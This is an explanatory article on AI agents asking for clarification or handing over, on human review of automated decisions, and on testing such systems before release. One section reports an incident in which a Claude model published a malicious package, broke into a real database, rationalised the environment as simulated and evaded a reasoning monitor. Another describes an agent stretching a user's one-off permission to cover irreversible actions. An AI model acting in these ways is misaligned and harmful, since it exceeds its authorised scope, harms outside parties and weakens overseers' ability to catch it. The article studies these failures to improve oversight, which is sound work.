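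An agent has to ask its question before it acts. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellation requests that could apply to more than one record. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with the cancellation in some runs, and in 63% of those it mentioned the other matching record in its final message, after the cancellation could no longer be undone.

Agents can also apply a user's permission too broadly. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked before deleting one small file, and the user told it to "just do it". The agent saved a note that the user preferred action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". A service should store each approval with the action it covered and an expiry date, and should not let the agent extend it. Questions should also be narrow. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" settled 97.5% of simple permission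 questions but was far less reliable when the agent had also asked for a fact.

### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 completed turns from its coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent stopped itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

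These figures show that the agent asks more often when tasks are harder, but Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show whether it asks at the right moments. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so an agent could ask often and still miss most of the occasions that matter. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to classify both samples.

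Developers may also have little incentive to improve this behaviour. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) points out that a leaderboard for AI tool use gives no credit for clarifying questions, so it can't distinguish an agent that asks before an irreversible action from one that doesn't. Yet in *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), where programming agents worked from descriptions with details removed, requiring them to question a simulated user improved their results by up to 74%. These agents used models that are now old, and they rarely asked unless explicitly instructed to.

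### When to ask during a long task

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They reason that it can't help with work the agent has already committed:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. To test this, the researchers removed one detail from a task and supplied it at a chosen point, whether or not the agent had asked. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never got the detail succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% when the detail arrived 10% of the way through the task, but only to 50% when it arrived 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, supplying the detail no longer helped.

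Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent. An answer halfway through the task still helped slightly, but one at 90% left agents worse off than no answer. In the paper's coding tasks, however, a missing constraint supplied at 90% still raised success from 56% to 68%. This contradicts the paper's summary, which extends the finding about late answers to every kind of information. Some groups contained only a handful of tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

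The researchers then ran 100 sessions per model in which agents could ask for the missing detail. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions came too late to clarify a goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. That seems harsh because every task was missing something, although agents could complete some of them anyway.

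Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a rule for handing over partway through a task. The agent hands over to a stronger model, not to a person. If b is the agent's estimated chance of success and q is the stronger model's, the simple version is to hand over when:

b < q − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of the remaining steps ÷ cost of an error)

Without the last term, this is the threshold for a fallible reviewer. The last term makes the agent hand over sooner when it has a lot of work left to do.

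The simple version can hand a task to a person too early because it doesn't account for what the agent might learn by continuing. In Shaikh's simulation, it required an 82.8% chance of success at the first step, when the average chance was 60%, and it handed over 68% of tasks. A version that included the value of waiting handed over 40% and got more answers right (96.0% compared with 93.4%). This version allowed the agent to continue with a very low estimated chance of success until the last step, when the threshold jumped to 75%.

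Waiting was safe in that simulation because errors did no harm until the final answer. An agent that sends messages or moves money along the way can do harm earlier, so its designers should treat each irreversible step as a deadline and apply the stricter final threshold there.

Shaikh also tried a simpler fixed threshold on 257 programming tasks, with a small model that could hand tasks over to one nearly five times its size. Handing over 37% of tasks raised the share solved from 62.3% to 74.7%. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, but each token from the large model takes more compute, so the total compute was probably higher. The large model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so those 43 would need a different kind of help.

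If the helper is a person, the decision to hand over must also account for the wait. Good estimates matter more than a refined rule. In the simulation, Shaikh made some failing attempts look like successes. As their share rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the agent handed over less often.

An agent that works alone also never finds out whether help would have improved the result. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) describes a system that occasionally requests help at random on cases that seem not to need it. The system uses the results to adjust its threshold and limit how often it works alone when help would have mattered. In tests on four kinds of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system requested help far less often than the model did when deciding for itself, and missed no more of the cases where help would have mattered.

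### When an agent explains the evidence away

More evidence helps only if the system takes it into account. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository for Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later showed the output of each of the model's actions, without the history, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs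 to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

Stronger evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took out-of-bounds actions about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was explicitly told that the host was live on the public internet.

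Reminders quickly lost their effect. A message saying that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, 55% when one turn came in between, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches a dangerous step, so software should repeat the warning at that step or block the action until someone approves it.

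Asking the agent whether it is sure would not have been enough. When the model conceded some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which read the model's reasoning, would also have missed the incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A second opinion therefore needs to be independent of the agent. A designer could give a fresh copy of the model the raw outputs without the agent's explanation, though a copy may share the original's other weaknesses.

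Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but it continued in most replays, so stopping may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The exercises ran without the models' usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

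## Making human review catch the errors

If a request is still in doubt after a further check, the system can pass it to a person. This helps only if the person decides such cases better than the system would have. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct evidence that it works, because automation bias, workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

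### What oversight policies assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. The policies that require meaningful involvement don't define it, and Green finds little evidence that the measures they promote, such as explanations, improve decisions.

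Green also objects that a human reviewer can make a poor algorithm look acceptable. If an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in a written report why it suits the decision, and show that people can oversee it as planned. The evidence would come from laboratory tests, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

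Green is mainly concerned with people who must check a system that predicts better than they do. An account service that escalates only its doubtful cases partly avoids this problem, because those are the cases where the system is weakest. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that supports this approach. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but when the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

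### How people respond to wrong advice

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve an algorithm's results when they can correct them. Their 292 participants, mostly students, used short profiles to predict American pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test. They chose between an algorithm's recommendation and another person's, and the researchers had selected the two recommendations to be almost identical. One group had to submit the chosen recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised the share of choices in favour of the algorithm from 66% to 73% and the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

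The participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they adjusted the least accurate recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, less often than the others (60% compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts. One likely reason is that the participants and the algorithm used the same profile of each pupil, so neither would have predicted that a pupil would do far better than the profile implied. The loss of accuracy was small, and Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary by the same researchers, says the trade-off probably depends on the reviewer's expertise and information.

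Professionals also follow wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

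| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice. Even so, the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

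Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Half of the physicians received suggestions with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases. That half averaged 73.3%, versus 84.9% for the others, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation.

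Reviewers can also lose accuracy by underusing good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

### Why the bias is weaker in some studies

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four studies without it gave experts tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts tasks unlike their jobs, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The few that reported bias among experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

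Ziadeh and Knoche think motivation explains much of the difference. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer, so they may do the minimum. The tasks differed too. Many of the studies that found bias asked for predictions that are hard to check against the available data, such as whether someone would reoffend. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to verify.

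It may also help if reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found rates of automation bias below 10% among both West Point cadets and the general public. Its participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice.

Expertise alone can't be the explanation, since the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task. But they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and no patient's health depended on their answers. For a service, the most useful difference is whether the reviewer can check the advice. A reviewer who sees only the same device and location signals as the system has to guess whether it is wrong, while one who can phone the account's owner can find out.

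### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a service makes a million decisions a day and escalates 1% of them. At five minutes each, the 10,000 cases take 833 hours a day to review. A reviewer who spends six hours of each shift on cases can complete 72, so the service needs about 139 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days a week, it must employ about 195 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness.

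A team of 139 reviewers is still too small, because it can complete 10,008 cases a day, only eight more than usually arrive. If escalations rise by 10% for one day, 992 cases will be left over, and the team will need 124 ordinary days to clear them. With 150 reviewers, 200 cases would be left over and cleared the next day.

Queues also form on ordinary days because cases arrive unevenly. For one reviewer, with cases arriving at random and review times that vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives:

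average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up.

| Share of time in use | Average wait before a five-minute review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

A large team that shares one queue has much shorter waits than a small one when reviewers are equally busy, because somebody is nearly always about to finish a case. But waits still rise steeply as the team approaches full capacity, so keeping every reviewer busy all day means long waits for customers.

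### Rare thefts among harmless cases

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 escalated requests come from thieves. A reviewer who completes 72 requests a day will see one from a thief about every three working days. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.5% of the time, and might not hear about their mistakes for weeks, if at all.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully after many false alarms, as Axelsson expected of security officers. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when a system rarely fails in an obvious way. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests from new phones abroad has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. This expectation is hard to remove through training because it is usually correct.

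A manager therefore learns little from a reviewer's overall accuracy and should track their error rates for thieves and for owners separately.

### What the reviewer sees

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes the screen that fraud analysts used at one online retailer. The screen showed the model's risk score, an explanation of the score, and payment details such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a similar card-fraud setting, where analysts reviewed only payments with scores between 500 and 617. They could approve a payment, reject it or, rather than guess when unsure, pass it to a senior analyst, who was much more likely to be right but cost far more.

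Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available to the reviewer, and whether the reviewer can notice it and interpret it correctly. In the Instagram thefts, a reviewer would have needed to see the address on file beside the one the requester gave, with the difference highlighted. If the address on file had been three screens away, it would have been available, but a hurried reviewer might not have looked.

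A better screen helps with only some kinds of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues call this bias weak when someone follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they follow it despite having seen that evidence. Showing both addresses side by side deals with weak bias, but a reviewer with strong bias would see the mismatch and assume the system had already allowed for it.

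Explanations of the system's reasoning have had mixed results. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy when they came with simple, limited explanations. It also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance. An explanation that only supports the system's conclusion may persuade people even when the conclusion is wrong. Recchia and colleagues instead showed some participants an AI model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

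Case-by-case warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions on six cases. The suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion by three other language models. These physicians scored significantly higher. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The warnings also depend on the other models not making the same mistake.

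### Judging before seeing the verdict

Some of these problems might disappear if reviewers formed their own view before seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 people who judged three fictitious criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave the right verdict on the first two cases and the wrong one on the third. On the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

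The advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the verdict and could confirm or change their answer. At that step, 43.2% of them answered correctly, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging first also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Of those who judged first, 35.1% got both of the first two cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the AI's verdict.

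These results suggest that a service should record the reviewer's first judgment and not ask the same person to reconsider it after seeing the system's answer. If the reviewer and the system disagree, a second reviewer can take the case. Hiding the system's answer makes the most sense for escalated requests, where the system is least reliable, and less sense for requests it nearly always gets right. The participants were laypeople, so a service should test this arrangement on its own staff.

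### Time, effort and authority

The EDPS recommends matching review time to the judgment required. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver broke the law. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure worsened automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computer-assisted pathology, calls the evidence on time limits ambiguous.

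Extra time may not help if reviewers use it to confirm what they already believe. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched an AI model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. It would be more useful to give reviewers a specific task that could prove the system wrong, such as calling the phone number that was on the account before the request.

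The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If a reviewer can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse, some will approve despite having doubts. A service that needs written reasons should ask for them for both approvals and refusals.

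Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without harming their careers. Advisers in Poland's employment offices could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Throughput targets can also discourage overrides, since a reviewer judged on cases per hour falls behind by stopping to make a phone call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of reviewers who work under such targets.

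A reviewer's authority won't help if the employer's interests favor the wrong decision. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. A reviewer at a service that fears fraud losses more than lockouts will probably turn away too many account owners.

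The best reason to involve a person is that they can get information the system can't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people checking AI answers and found that the participants' own knowledge, which the model lacked, had probably contributed to the good results. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. A reset reviewer may keep it for longer, because a model won't have the owner's answers on the phone until a person or another system calls. This works only if the service gives reviewers permission and time to call.

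### Planted cases and second reviewers

Airport security software occasionally inserts an image of a threat, such as a weapon, into the X-ray of a bag at an unpredictable moment, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed it. The EDPS recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a model for keeping reviewers alert.

An account service could add staged thefts, based on real ones, to its review queue. It would need a fixed check to stop any test request that a reviewer approves from changing a real account. It should also plant unusual but legitimate requests, such as one from a traveller with a new phone, or reviewers may learn to refuse anything odd. If one case in 100 were staged, each reviewer would see about 14 in 20 working days. That is enough to measure the team but not to rank individuals, since catching 13 instead of 11 could easily be luck.

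Staged failures also help in training. The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience a system's failures during training show less automation bias afterwards, though Green notes that training does not eliminate it.

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes. If each catches 80% of thefts and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. But if either can refuse a request and each wrongly refuses 5% of owners, together they refuse nearly 10%. Their mistakes are also rarely independent, because a good forgery may fool both. Reviewing every case twice would double the staff, so a service should reserve second reviews for the most harmful actions.

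The second person can check the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without seeing each other's answers. The EDPS notes that separate judgments reduce the influence of the first opinion. They may also make it harder for either reviewer to rely on the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would act because they shared responsibility. One of the two should therefore be responsible for the final decision.

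### When nobody answers

If the time for review runs out before anyone has reviewed a case, the default should depend on which outcome does more harm. A request to change a recovery email should lapse, because approving it could give a thief lasting control of the account. A precautionary freeze on an account that somebody needs to earn a living should have a short deadline, after which the service either restores limited use or sends the case to an on-call reviewer.

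The service should tell requesters how long the wait is likely to be and what they can do in the meantime, such as trying again from a familiar device. It should also record a lapsed case as undecided. If it counts the lapse as a correct refusal, the next version of the model will be trained on data that labels the requester a thief.

### Attacks on the reviewers

An attacker who can't get past automated checks may try to persuade a person instead. In April 2025, attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which then stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had got in through a sophisticated impersonation of a particular person, using that person's details, and that a third party had been involved. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit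 by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. After attacks on several retailers that spring, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review how their help desks confirm a staff member's identity before resetting a password.

Personal details are weak proof of identity because a thief can buy or steal them, and so is a familiar voice now that software can imitate one. A help desk can end the call and ring back on a number on record before the request. For an employee, it can also ask a manager to confirm through a separate channel. The support software should block the reset until one of these steps is complete, so that a sympathetic or frightened agent can't skip it. This rule has to apply even when the caller claims to be a senior colleague or a member of the security team.

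Attackers can also overload the reviewers. If a script submits 20,000 doubtful reset requests, the team of 139 will need two full days to review them, while the attacker spends almost nothing. Genuine owners then wait behind the false requests, and hurried reviewers make more mistakes. If unanswered requests are approved automatically, the attacker can succeed without fooling a reviewer.

A service can limit how many requests from one device or network reach the review queue, and group similar requests so that one reviewer can handle them together. Reviewers should also take cases in order of likely harm instead of arrival, but reserve some capacity for older cases so that nobody waits indefinitely.

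### Who answers for a missed error

After a theft, the reviewer who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to blame. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors blamed the officers who had used the software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to use the system.

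Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, left its reviewers less room to act. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, management set targets that favoured volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

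Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, because the person ignored evidence that was easy to consult, but they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. A reviewer who had five minutes and could see the address on file may therefore share the blame for approving a reset to a different address. A reviewer who had 30 seconds and could see only a risk score does not, even if their name is on the approval.

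To tell these situations apart, a service must record what the reviewer's screen showed, how long the queue was and whether the reviewer had the power to refuse. It can then give the same case under the same conditions to several reviewers who don't know the outcome. If most of them approve it too, disciplining the first reviewer will not prevent the next theft, and the managers who set the conditions should answer for the decision.

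## Testing the system before and after it goes live

After a mistaken approval, a service can replay the case to find out who was at fault. Before it lets the system act alone, it also needs to know how often the system and its reviewers together will be wrong. Testing the model's accuracy doesn't measure this, because the model decides only some of the cases.

### The risk-coverage curve and the reliability of the whole

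Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a person. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines in a form equivalent to:

selective risk = share of all cases the system decides wrongly ÷ coverage

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the cases a system decides against the share of all cases it decides. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the method. An analyst sorts past cases with known outcomes from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on. Each point shows the error rate and coverage that would result if the service set its confidence threshold at that level. The table shows four points for 1,000 invented reset requests.

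| Coverage | Wrong automatic decisions | Selective risk | Share of all requests | Reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.8% |
| 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 36 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 95.4% |
| 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 92.0% |

The last column combines the system and its reviewers:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on automatic decisions + escalated share × reviewers' success rate

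At 80% coverage, the combined accuracy of the system and the reviewers is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 96.4%. Escalating more cases would lower it. Reducing coverage to 50% would send reviewers another 300 of every 1,000 requests, and they would get only about 270 of those right, while the system gets 286 right. At 80% coverage, reviewers handle a fifth of the requests but make 20 of the 36 mistakes, so training them may help more than improving the model. The calculation assumes that reviewers do equally well at every coverage level, which is unlikely because a more selective system changes the mix of cases they receive.

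*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends comparing systems across the whole curve by counting undetected errors as a share of all cases. Selective risk counts them as a share of only the cases the system decides itself, which can exaggerate one confident mistake. If the system's most confident decision is wrong, the selective risk curve starts at 100%, even though that is one error in 1,000 requests.

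Reliability also treats a theft and a lockout as equally bad, so a service needs a separate limit on wrong grants.

### Qualifying a policy on new cases

*READY or Not* (2026), by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, describes a procedure for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy. An organisation using it first defines what counts as a successful result, the reliability it is aiming for and the review policies it would consider. It runs the agent on every test case and records the answer, the agent's stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Then it splits the cases at random into two sets.

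The organisation tries different confidence thresholds on the development set and picks the cheapest policy that meets the reliability target. If every review costs the same, that is the policy with the fewest reviews. The organisation then freezes the policy and applies it to the held-out set. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability reaches the target. If the policy fails, the organisation can't adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases, because that would fit the policy to the test set.

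The researchers tried this on clinical audits with 16 AI systems and 750 cases, half of which they held out. Each system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was 76%, but the researchers aimed for 81% on the development set because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases often does so partly by luck. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and 46% without it.

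| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Break-even reviewer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Did not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 60% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either, but its lower limit missed the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and it met the development target only when everything was reviewed.

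Nobody actually reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and offered the break-even figure as a way to check whether the conclusion depends on that. It is the lowest reviewer success rate at which the policy would still qualify. Sonnet 5 decided 70.4% of the held-out cases alone, and the lower limit on its accuracy there was about 79.5%:

0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.826

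Replacing the 0.90 with 0.677 lowers the total to 0.76. A hospital can test its own reviewers against that number. If they got 85 of 100 escalated cases right, the lower limit on their success rate would be about 78%, which is enough for the Sonnet 5 policy but not for the GPT-5.4 one. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

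The gap between the two systems also depends on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, Sonnet 5 needs review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 68.8%. If reviewers are always right, the figures are 25.6% and 27.2%. Equally accurate systems can therefore need different amounts of review, but the size of the gap is specific to this study.

A target of 76% is also low. Reviewers supposedly achieve 90% without help, so automation in this study saves work but reduces accuracy. A simpler policy, which sent reviewers every "indeterminate" verdict and any other verdict below a confidence threshold, did about as well. It required review of 48.9% of verdicts on average, compared with 53.0% for a confidence threshold alone, although Chatrath and colleagues had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A service should test a few simple rules like this before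 it builds a complicated one.

### How many audits a claim needs

An audit establishes the truth about a past decision, for instance by contacting the account's owner through details that were on file before the request. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n random audits find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, which is about:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

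If 3,000 audits find no errors, they support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%. At ten minutes each, they take 500 hours. One error raises the number of audits needed for the same claim to about 4,750, and five errors raise it to about 10,500. The team has to set the number of audits in advance, because the 0.1% limit no longer holds if the team stops whenever the results look good.

Less ambitious claims need far fewer cases. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the rule to deciding when to stop checking an AI system's work. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 200, as in the earlier threshold example, review costs more than it saves once the error rate is below 2.5%, and about 120 audits that find no errors can show that. Lijo recommends auditing the final result without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it, so that the auditor is not more lenient with either.

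The audited cases must also be independent of one another. Ten requests from one customer, or ten runs of an agent on the same request, do not count as ten cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that the test cases must represent real use and that good results must carry over to cases outside the test.

A system that passes an audit may still be riskier than it seems. Suppose a service automatically grants about 3,700 reset requests a day. If just under 0.1% of those requests came from thieves, they would still gain access to almost four accounts a day.

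### Attackers who change their methods

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that future requests will resemble the audited ones, but attackers look for an unusual request that works and then repeat it. If a fault affects one ordinary request in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random audits will miss it. Once attackers find the fault, they can send thousands of requests a day that trigger it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves the more general result that no test can rule out an attacker who behaves normally until the test is over. A service therefore also needs monitoring that can withdraw the system's permission to act.

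Simulated attacks cover some of what random audits miss. Testers should try to get past each fixed check by every route, including through a chatbot, and then stage thefts in which the thief copies the owner's device and location. They should also combine actions, such as changing a recovery email and then requesting a reset.

Kaur shows that the value of such a test depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems. Suppose a staged attack would succeed 90% of the time against a system with a serious fault and 10% of the time against a sound one. A single failed attack then cuts the odds of a serious fault by a factor of nine. Equally strong evidence that an error rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would require about 4,400 random cases with no errors. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence. Testers can check whether their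 attacks distinguish between the two by running them against an older version with a known fault.

### Running silently, then releasing in stages

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the new system receives live requests and records what it would do, while the old process still makes every decision. This exposes problems that saved test cases can miss, such as a device lookup that times out on busy mornings.

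The old process can be wrong, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the new system is right. If both would grant a thief's request, comparing their decisions won't reveal the mistake. Auditors should examine the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

A silent run also can't test a further check, because the requester never receives it. Chatrath and colleagues similarly say that an organisation can replay saved results to test a policy that only accepts or escalates finished work, but has to run the policy live or in a simulation if it changes what happens next.

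The first live stage should therefore be small. The service with 5,000 daily requests could start with 5% of accounts and would make about 2,600 automatic grants in two weeks. If 0.5% of grants went to thieves, it should expect about 13 thefts. It should choose accounts at random and keep each one in the same group, so that a thief can't retry until a request reaches the weaker process. Each stage should last at least as long as owners usually take to report a theft.

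If the old process was safe, the service can leave some accounts on it for comparison. Without that comparison, a rise in crime across all services could look like a fault in the new system.

### Outcomes that nobody reports

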